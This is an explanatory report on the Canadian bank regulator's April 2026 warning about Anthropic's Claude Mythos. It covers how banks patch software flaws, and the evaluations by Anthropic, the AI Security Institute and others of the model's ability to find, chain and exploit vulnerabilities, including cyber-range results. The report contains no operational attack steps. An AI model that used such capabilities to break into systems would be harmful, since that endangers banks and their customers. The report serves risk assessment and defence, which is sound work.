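# OSFI's April 2026 warning to Canadian banks about Anthropic's Claude Mythos

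## The regulator, the model and how banks fix software flaws

On 29 April 2026 the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal agency that supervises Canada's banks, emailed the chief technology, information security and risk officers of the country's banks and insurers. OSFI warned them that advanced AI models, including Claude Mythos from the American company Anthropic, leave institutions less time to deal with cyber risks. The public learned of the email on 13 July 2026, when Reuters reported on a partly redacted copy it had requested under Canada's Access to Information Act, which lets people ask for records held by federal bodies.

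### What OSFI is and what it can do

OSFI is a prudential regulator, which means it supervises the soundness of financial institutions. A separate agency handles consumer protection. OSFI says it oversees more than 400 financial institutions and 1,200 pension plans. The institutions include every bank operating in Canada, federal trust and loan companies, insurers, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. The pension plans are private plans under federal rules, such as those for telecommunications and transport employees. According to OSFI, the bodies it regulates fund it through fees, and it reports to Parliament through the Minister of Finance. The federal cabinet appoints its head, the Superintendent, for seven years and can remove that person only for cause.

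The Government of Canada's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions Act* (1985) has long required OSFI to determine whether institutions are in sound financial condition and obey the law. In 2023 Parliament added a duty to determine whether they have adequate policies and procedures against threats to their "integrity or security", including foreign interference. OSFI must also monitor system-wide events that could hurt institutions' finances. An AI model that helps attackers break into many banks at once would plausibly fall under both the security and monitoring duties. The Act also recognises that institutions can fail even under supervision and that their boards of directors are responsible for managing them, so banks run their own software while OSFI supervises how they handle it.

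The Superintendent nonetheless has strong powers under the Government of Canada's *Bank Act* (1991). The Superintendent may sign a "prudential agreement" with a bank, a contract that commits it to particular safety measures. If a bank's policies against security threats are inadequate, or the bank does not follow them, the Superintendent may direct it to take any measures the Superintendent considers necessary. The bank normally gets a chance to respond first, but if waiting might harm the public interest, the Superintendent can issue a temporary direction that takes effect immediately and lasts up to 15 days. If the bank disobeys, the Superintendent can ask a court to order compliance. The Superintendent can also remove unsuitable directors and senior officers. In grave cases, the Superintendent can take control of a bank's assets, such as when the bank is insolvent or when leaving its current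 directors in charge would seriously harm its integrity or security.

### Laws, guidelines and bulletins

OSFI exerts most of its everyday influence through documents with much less legal force than the Bank Act. Its guidelines set long-term expectations, often after consultation with the industry. OSFI's *Guidelines and regulatory notices* explains that guidelines are not laws, but that the agency expects institutions to follow them and may scrutinise more closely any that do not. When a risk appears suddenly, OSFI can issue a regulatory notice, which sets temporary expectations without consultation; the agency gives a cybersecurity threat as an example of such a risk.

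For frontier AI, OSFI used an even weaker instrument, a technology risk bulletin. OSFI states on its *Technology Risk Bulletin* page that bulletins "are not regulatory expectations". They describe sound practices that institutions can adopt at their discretion.

That makes the April bulletin sound toothless, which is not quite right. In OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency tied its suggestions to three guidelines that institutions already had to take seriously:

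- Guideline B-13 covers technology and cyber risk: who is accountable for it, how an institution runs and repairs its systems, and how it defends them. OSFI published it in 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2024, as the law firm Torys notes in Torys' *Understanding B-13* (2024).
- Guideline E-21 covers operational resilience, which OSFI's *Operational Risk Management and Resilience* (2024) defines as the ability to keep delivering operations, especially critical ones, through disruption. In April 2026 it was still partly in its phase-in period; OSFI's *Backgrounder* gives 1 September 2026 as the date for full adherence.
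- Guideline B-10 covers third parties, such as cloud providers and payment systems. Its central rule, in OSFI's *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline*, is that an institution remains accountable for work it hands to others. It took effect on 1 May 2024, according to OSFI.

These guidelines mostly state principles and leave the details to each institution. B-13 calls for "timely" patching in proportion to the risk but sets no deadline in days. If attackers get faster, a patching schedule that was timely in 2024 may no longer be timely, even if the guideline stays the same. OSFI's supervisors use the guidelines to judge how well an institution manages its risks, and a poor enough assessment could lead to a binding direction under the Bank Act. This may help explain why OSFI saw no need for new rules. A spokesperson said in April that it planned no short-term changes to its guidelines, according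 to Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about three weeks before OSFI's email. It is an example of frontier AI, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Frontier artificial intelligence* defines as the most recent, capable and advanced models available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

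*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic had not set out to build a hacking tool. This matters to a bank regulator because any developer whose models get better at programming should expect the same side effect. Anthropic predicted that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

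The company therefore held the model back from general release. It gave selected organisations access under Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability became widely available. It also wanted time to build safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic worried more about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join these into a complete break-in than about its ability to find flaws.

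Anthropic sells the model, so its own account of how capable the model is deserves some caution. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a step up over earlier models. The restriction did not last long in its original form. A version of Mythos became generally available in July as Fable 5, according to *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

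### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a method that uses the vulnerability, such as an input that corrupts a program's memory so that it runs the attacker's commands. Epoch AI, a research group, treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate abilities and points out that an attacker needs both.

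A single vulnerability often gives an attacker only limited access. Chaining means combining several to gain access that none gives alone. Anthropic reported that its model had done this in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and had gone from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Chaining undermines the common practice of saving effort by repairing severe flaws and letting minor ones wait. *Technology and Cyber Risk Management* (2022), the text of OSFI's Guideline B-13, had already asked institutions to consider what vulnerabilities of any risk level could do in combination.

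Between the discovery of a flaw and its repair inside a bank, a good deal has to happen:

1. Someone discovers the flaw. If attackers learn of it while no fix exists, it is a zero-day. Anthropic uses the word more broadly, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. Its announcement that it had found thousands of zero-days therefore did not mean that criminals were using thousands of them.
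2. A well-meaning finder discloses the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software. Anthropic has human experts check the most severe reports before it sends them, so as not to bury maintainers in work. It withholds the technical details until there is a fix or until a deadline passes, at most 135 days after the report.
3. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. The release also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the hole was. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day: people know about it, but many users have yet to install the patch.
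4. The bank tests the patch. Under B-13, it should try patches out before they reach the systems that serve customers, and should document, assess and approve each change. The same person should not be able to write a change, authorise it and put it into service. There is room for an emergency procedure, but that too needs controls.
5. The bank installs the patch and verifies the result, on every affected machine. One forgotten server can be enough for an attacker, which is why B-13 also calls for an up-to-date inventory of technology.

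An attacker can act from the moment a working exploit exists until the bank has finished the last of these steps. Before the patch comes out, the bank can only limit the damage through what OSFI calls compensating controls, such as restricting access to the vulnerable system or separating it from the rest of the network. Once the patch is out, how long the danger lasts depends on how quickly the bank acts.

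Traditional patching assumes that defenders have days or weeks between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. Suppose a bank takes ten days after a patch's release to test and install it. If attackers need three weeks from the release to build an exploit, the bank finishes eleven days before they do. If an AI model lets them build it in one day, the bank is exposed for nine days.

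Defenders can use the same models, and Carlini and colleagues expect them to gain more than attackers in the long run. They also expect a rough period first, probably because finding flaws had become much faster while checking and repairing them still depended heavily on people. When they wrote, after several weeks of searching, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found with the model. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the search was recent and Anthropic was deliberately pacing its reports.

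### Why banks are slow to patch

Banks run a lot of old software. Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that cybersecurity experts saw Mythos as a significant challenge to the industry's "legacy technology systems". The Next Web writes that banks have some of the oldest software of any industry, but it gives no data for the comparison. Old software is harder to patch because manufacturers eventually stop supporting their products, and a flaw discovered after that may never get a patch. B-13 asks institutions to replace or upgrade technology before its maintenance ends. For a system at the centre of a bank, that is too large a project to finish between a warning and an attack.

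Much of the software is also outside the bank's control. When a flaw is in a cloud provider's system, the bank has to wait for the provider to repair it but remains accountable for the service under B-10. Many banks use the same providers, so one unrepaired flaw can expose several of them together. OSFI calls this systemic concentration risk. It asks each institution to assess that risk "to the greatest extent possible", and so seems to concede that a single bank can see little of its competitors' suppliers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the federal government's technical authority on the subject, lists vendor concentration among the trends making the country more vulnerable. In the April bulletin, OSFI added that suppliers might struggle to keep services running amid constant repairs.

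Banks also worry about breaking working software, since a bad patch can stop payments or lock customers out of their accounts. OSFI warned in the same bulletin that frequent patching and updating can raise the risk of outages and instability. Its guideline B-13 calls for patches at the earliest opportunity, but also for changes that cause minimal disruption. Under guideline E-21, a bank must set a "tolerance for disruption", the most disruption it can withstand in severe but plausible circumstances.

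OSFI's bulletin gave no figures for how long Canadian institutions take to install a patch or how often patches cause outages. Without them, nobody outside the banks can tell how much of the delay is careful testing and how much is avoidable. This matters because a bank can cut avoidable delay at little risk, while cutting tests makes a break-in less likely but an outage more likely.

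## What tests showed Claude Mythos could do

In the April bulletin, OSFI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview "can identify, chain, and generate vulnerability exploits at machine speed". The agency did not define machine speed or mention any tests of its own. Its list of related documents included one evaluation of the model, by the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's technical report of 7 April, which was already public and far more detailed, was not on the list.

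### What Anthropic found

A small team at Anthropic spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to look for flaws in real software, mostly open-source code. The team chose real software partly because the model already scored close to the maximum on many of the company's existing tests. Also, if nobody has reported a flaw before, the model cannot have learned it from its training data.

The team put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. Many copies of the model ran in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported vulnerability was real and important.

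Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Contractors who checked 198 of the reports by hand agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated from this to more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. The extrapolation is a bit shaky because the company sent its most severe reports to human reviewers, so the 198 may not resemble the rest. Anthropic could publicly describe only a small fraction of the flaws because so few had been patched at that point.

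Some of the examples it did describe should worry a bank much more than others. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would let a remote attacker crash machines. Anthropic found it in a batch of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which human reviewers and years of automated testing had missed. Anthropic thought an attacker would struggle to turn that flaw into a working exploit. In a third case, the model found a flaw in software that cloud providers use to keep customers' systems separate, but failed to build a working exploit.

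The results on exploits differed more from those of earlier models. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had built working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The target was a stripped-down version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences, so these exploits would not necessarily take over a user's computer. In another test, on roughly a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none.

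Anthropic also described the model combining four vulnerabilities into a single attack on a web browser. A similar chained attack on the Linux kernel took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Carlini and colleagues write that turning a known flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. They also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

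### The AI Security Institute's evaluation

The AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The second kind, a cyber range, is closer to a real attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and performance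 was still improving at that limit. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part.

These conditions were easier than those an attacker would meet at a bank. AISI gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Under Guideline B-13, OSFI expects institutions to detect and respond to intrusions, so a Canadian bank should have both defenders and defensive software. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

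On 29 April, there was good evidence, mostly from Anthropic, for OSFI's statement that Mythos could find and exploit flaws. Anthropic's examples also supported the claim that it could chain flaws together, as did AISI's range, more loosely, where the model had to string dozens of steps together. The claim of "machine speed" had the weakest support. AISI reported steps and tokens, not hours, and Anthropic's examples took somewhere between a night and a day. That is very fast for this kind of work, but "machine speed" suggests something closer to seconds. However, for a bank that needs ten days to install a patch, it makes little difference whether the exploit takes an hour or a day.

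OSFI also unknowingly cited a test of a weaker model than the one in use. On 13 May, AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview that solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Project Glasswing participants had had this newer version since 7 April.

### Reasons for doubt

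Most of the striking numbers came from Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy" in the data, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It has published digital fingerprints of some of its unreleased reports, which will let it prove later that it had the documents in April, but Carlini and colleagues concede that a fingerprint does not show what a document contains.

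By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

Later data show the same pattern. Nearly five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Among the flaws that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. It seems that the model's findings were mostly real but that it overrated the severity of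 many.

Garrity is more critical. He doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its findings are real, and points out that the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate reports (247) than fixed flaws (202). But 247 is only 9% of the 2,736 reports in the ledger, which is about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right. Rejecting a bad report also takes less time than repairing a real flaw, so rejections will tend to show up first. His stronger complaint is that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed 202.

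Either number is small compared with the 26,153 findings Anthropic had by then. As of the May figures, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. It was still early in the reporting period, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released quietly. Even so, this is good evidence for the part of OSFI's warning that concerned patching, and it does not depend on Anthropic's claims about the model's ability.

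Other critics accept the findings but deny that Mythos was needed to make them. Epoch AI collected the evidence for this view in June. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview, only one of which identified a genuine vulnerability, which was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier AI tools had. Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the increase in discoveries may partly reflect higher spending.

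Epoch AI largely agrees with the critics about finding flaws. It thinks earlier models were already very good at this, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. (The ledger gives some reason to doubt the second.) Epoch AI disagrees with the critics about building exploits. It combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a few weeks later and had been called its equal by critics, was about three months ahead.

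Two sets of tests by university researchers show the gap most clearly. Cheng and colleagues reported the results in May. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview got as far as running its own commands on 21 of them, and no other model did so on any of them in the same set-up. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws, and some defences were switched off for the test. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 within two hours, against 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models on both, though ExploitBench's creators checked the results.

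The argument that cheaper models can find the same flaws should give banks little comfort. If attackers can use a small model that anyone can download, keeping Mythos from the public protects banks less than Anthropic hoped. The threat OSFI warned about would still be real, even if OSFI was perhaps wrong to single out Mythos.

### How many flaws, and how fast

In July two financial institutions tried to put numbers on the change. The first was the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, counted entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, taking only those with a severity score of nine or more out of ten:

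| Period | Critical flaws published per day |
|---|---|
| 2018–21 | about 7 |
| 2022–25 | 10 |
| 1 April to 18 May 2026 | almost 20 |

They also found that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced the model. They warn that the catalogue also grows with the software industry and with the number of people looking for flaws, so AI does not explain all of its growth.

An extra ten critical flaws a day over those seven weeks adds up to nearly 500, but as of 22 May, only 65 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had both a patch and a public advisory. Most of the increase must therefore have come from Anthropic's partners fixing their own products, people using other AI tools, or causes unrelated to AI. A rise in published flaws also does not necessarily mean that attacks have risen. Much of it comes from defenders finding and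 fixing flaws, although attackers can study each published fix.

Aldasoro and colleagues also explain that this sort of work suits AI because attacks go through well-known stages with immediate feedback. At each stage, the computer under attack returns error messages, logs or code that a model can use to check whether the step worked. Defenders can benefit from the same feedback, but they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in.

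The BIS estimate of the cost of an attack needs more caution. It puts a full attempt of 100 million tokens at $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest. AISI's own estimate for a run of the same length with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 is about $85, less than a tenth of the BIS figure for comparable models. These figures also cover attempts rather than successful attacks, and a cheaper model may get stuck halfway through the network.

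The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, describes a "collapse of defensive time buffers" in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Models can reportedly work out what a newly released patch repairs and produce a working exploit in well under a day. The time between the first attack on a flaw and widespread automated attacks would then shrink from weeks to hours.

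The board itself used the word "reportedly". It acknowledges that there is little data on real-world use, and its figure of hours is an estimate of what models make possible, not a measurement of what criminals have done. But this is probably the right danger for banks to focus on. According to *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), much of the real harm from hacking comes from flaws that already have a patch, on machines whose owners have not installed it.

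The ESRB also made the jump in ability look slightly bigger than it was. It compared the average result for models from late 2025, which completed 34% of The Last Ones, with the best attempts by the newest models, which completed all of it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps, or 69%, in AISI's April test, which is still double the earlier average within months.

### Newer models

Mythos Preview soon lost its lead. GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and it scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. (AISI first published a score of 73% for Mythos Preview.) In June Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at hacking. On one set of simulated attacks cited by Epoch AI, it completed 36.7% of runs, against 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

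AISI also tracks how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. It is hard to say by how much, because AISI had started to run out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time.

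It may matter more to banks when similar models reach people whom no AI company can monitor or cut off. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, and users can often remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The strongest, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. An attempt with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warned, however, that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the closed models' latest jump in ability.

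Later tests also came closer to the conditions of a live bank. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers two newer OpenAI models and the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, a weakly defended network in which AISI had planted a route to takeover, Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Zero Energy's design went through a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in 11 times before a technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt.

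Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. That is better evidence of machine speed than OSFI had in April. The test was still less realistic than an attack on a real bank, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI has yet to publish results for Anthropic's models on this range. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not wait for those results before saying, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI had changed the calculation of risk for every organisation.

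Real-world attacks have been slower to change. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. In early November, British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

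Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses. If banks face the same pattern, their most urgent exposure is to known weaknesses they have not yet repaired, which attackers can exploit without Mythos.

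## The April meetings and the email of 29 April

OSFI sent its email after three weeks of talks about Mythos between officials and banks, first in Washington and then in Canada. Almost everything the public knows about those talks comes from spokespeople and unnamed sources, who have given a fairly good account of who met and when but few details of what the participants told each other.

### The American meeting of 7 April

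On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury in Washington. The meeting stayed private until Bloomberg reported it two days later. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks of Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

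They called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which already belonged to Project Glasswing, could not attend. Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, which means trouble at any of them could spread through the financial system.

Bloomberg's sources described an urgent meeting at short notice, while Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, made it sound more casual when he confirmed it on Fox News. *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the bankers were in town for other meetings and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury". Hassett also spoke of "a sense of urgency". Both accounts can be true, since many of the executives had come to Washington for a gathering of the Financial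 Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders.

Hassett added that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This is compatible with Anthropic's stated reasons for the restriction, but only Hassett described American officials as having a say over the timing.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that label in court. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the financial system and had nothing to do with this dispute. That seems plausible, because the Federal Reserve supervises banks and had no part in the dispute. According to a source in Claims Journal, Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before the announcement.

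The officials had little evidence specific to banks. Bloomberg Government pointed out that none of Anthropic's published examples involved a financial institution. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's site read data from another site the victim was using. Anthropic gave the victim's bank as an example of such a site. Bessent and Powell were inferring the risk to banks from what the model could do to software in general.

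### The Canadian meeting of 10 April

On Friday 10 April, the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group met to discuss Claude Mythos. The Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, leads this partnership of public bodies and private companies. In normal times, the group runs exercises such as crisis simulations. If an operational failure threatens the financial system, members can activate the group to share details of the incident, contain it together and keep their public statements consistent.

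The membership list on Bank of Canada's *Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group* has 18 organisations:

- Eight are authorities: the Bank of Canada, the finance department, OSFI, the federal deposit insurer, the consumer protection agency, the agency that tracks money laundering, Quebec's financial regulator, and the Communications Security Establishment, the intelligence agency that includes the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
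- Three run payment or market systems: Payments Canada, the debit network Interac, and TMX Group, which owns the Toronto Stock Exchange.
- Seven are financial institutions: the six largest banks and Desjardins, a cooperative group based in Quebec.

Alexis Corbett, the Bank of Canada's chief operating officer, chairs the group. Its two co-chairs are the heads of information security at the Bank of Canada and at National Bank of Canada, which is a commercial bank despite its name.

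News reports mostly described who belonged to the group, not who attended the meeting. Bloomberg's source called the meeting "executive-level", and a finance ministry spokesperson told Reuters that the ministry, the Bank of Canada and bank executives had met. iPhone in Canada's *Why Canadian Bank CEOs Are Worried About Anthropic's New Mythos AI* (2026) mentions chief executives in its title but reports only that "bank executives and federal regulators" attended. These reports don't establish that the heads of Canada's big banks were there, as bank heads were at the Treasury meeting. The banks could just as well have sent their security and operations chiefs.

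Officials disclosed very little about the discussion. *Minister meeting with Anthropic over Mythos AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Paul Badertscher, a Bank of Canada spokesperson, confirmed that members had met to share "information and perspectives about developments regarding cyber-related events". The finance ministry's spokesperson was more specific, saying that AI and Anthropic's new model were among the topics.

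According to iPhone in Canada, Badertscher also told the Globe and Mail that this was a situational awareness meeting, not an emergency response to a hack. Under the Bank of Canada's published rules, members can request such a meeting when nobody has activated the group, so Badertscher's description implies that the group had not switched into its crisis role. Bloomberg's source likewise said that the members had not been discussing any active or imminent threat.

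It is unclear from these published statements who asked for the meeting, what prompted it, what information the members exchanged, or whether anyone promised to do anything afterwards. The Canadians met the day after news of the American meeting broke and may have been reacting to it, but the group's members could instead have arranged their meeting in response to Anthropic's announcement on the Tuesday.

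An OSFI spokesperson told Bloomberg that day that the agency was in "active conversations" with institutions to raise awareness and to assess what the model might mean for the financial system's resilience. The spokesperson said OSFI would also keep sharing "threat and mitigation information" in coordination with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The email 19 days later appears to continue that work. It had a wider audience than the meeting, because the resiliency group's members include no smaller banks or dedicated insurance companies.

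### What Canadian officials said in public

On Monday 13 April, Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, said that department officials would meet Anthropic that evening and that he would meet the company the next day. He described the government's main goal as protecting "Canadians, Canadian data and our institutions", Karadeglija reported.

Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, spoke to journalists on Friday 17 April while attending the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Washington. He said financial systems needed to "come to grips" with managing AI risks "on an ongoing basis", according to Narcity's *World must grapple with AI risks* (2026), a Canadian Press report. Macklem confirmed that he had spoken to Powell about the American approach.

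Macklem said, "I don't think anybody knows the full implications at this point". Policy-makers and financial institutions were still in early discussions. But Macklem did not think they needed to fully understand Mythos before acting, because another model would soon pose the same problem. Any model that could both reveal and exploit flaws would make strong security more valuable. OSFI took the same view in the April bulletin, writing that frontier AI "is not a discrete or time-limited event". This view is a better basis for planning than the details of one product, and it has held up, since other models soon caught up with Mythos Preview.

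François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, attended the same meetings and called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for and respond to new technologies. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, also quotes him as saying that the model "requires our full attention" and reports that he wanted to raise it with counterparts from other countries. Neither Champagne nor Macklem announced any measures for banks in these remarks.

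Part of the confusion in Washington was over how much Anthropic was sharing with officials and banks outside the United States, even as the IMF advised countries to stay "at the frontier" of developments in cyber threats. The Star reported that one executive at a European bank had only been promised a briefing. A regulator given so little information has to rely heavily on other people's tests, as OSFI did when it cited the AI Security Institute.

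Mythos arrived too late to shape OSFI's main planning document of the spring, an annual risk outlook dated 14 April. The outlook's key risks all concerned lending, funding and non-bank finance, according to BLG's *Federal Financial Institutions Legislative and Regulatory Reporter* (2026), a law firm's monthly list of official publications.

### Who received the email

Reuters dates the email to 29 April, a Wednesday. OSFI addressed it to three kinds of executive:

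- Chief technology officers, who usually run an institution's systems and the work of updating them.
- Chief information security officers, who are responsible for defending those systems.
- Chief risk officers, who judge how much risk the institution as a whole is taking and report on it to senior management and the board.

It was sensible to write to all three officers about patching, because they often want different things. A security chief may want a patch installed immediately, while a technology chief worries about an outage and a risk officer has to weigh that danger against the danger of delay. If OSFI had written only to the security chiefs, they would still have needed to persuade their technology and risk colleagues.

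It is less clear how many institutions received the email. *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (Balu, 2026) reports in its opening line that OSFI had warned the country's "largest financial institutions". The next paragraph describes the recipients as executives "across the financial industry, including the big banks and insurers". Either description could fit a mailing to every institution OSFI supervises or to a few dozen. The number matters because a small trust company with a handful of technology staff probably needed the advice more than Royal Bank of Canada did.

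### The two sentences Reuters quoted

Only two sentences of the email are public, because OSFI redacted other parts before releasing it. In the first, OSFI wrote that advanced AI models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos, significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation".

"Mitigation" includes compensating controls as well as patching. OSFI was claiming that institutions had less time for any of these measures, but it did not estimate in that sentence how much less.

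OSFI also used the present tense, writing that the models "compress" the timeframe, though Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to selected organisations on 29 April. OSFI may have meant advanced models in general and expected attackers to obtain comparable ones, as Anthropic had predicted. Or it may have meant that Mythos puts pressure on banks even when only defenders have it, because each new patch also helps attackers. The sentence fits either reading, and OSFI made both points in the April bulletin, where it discussed attackers adopting frontier AI and the strain of "continuous vulnerability discovery and remediation".

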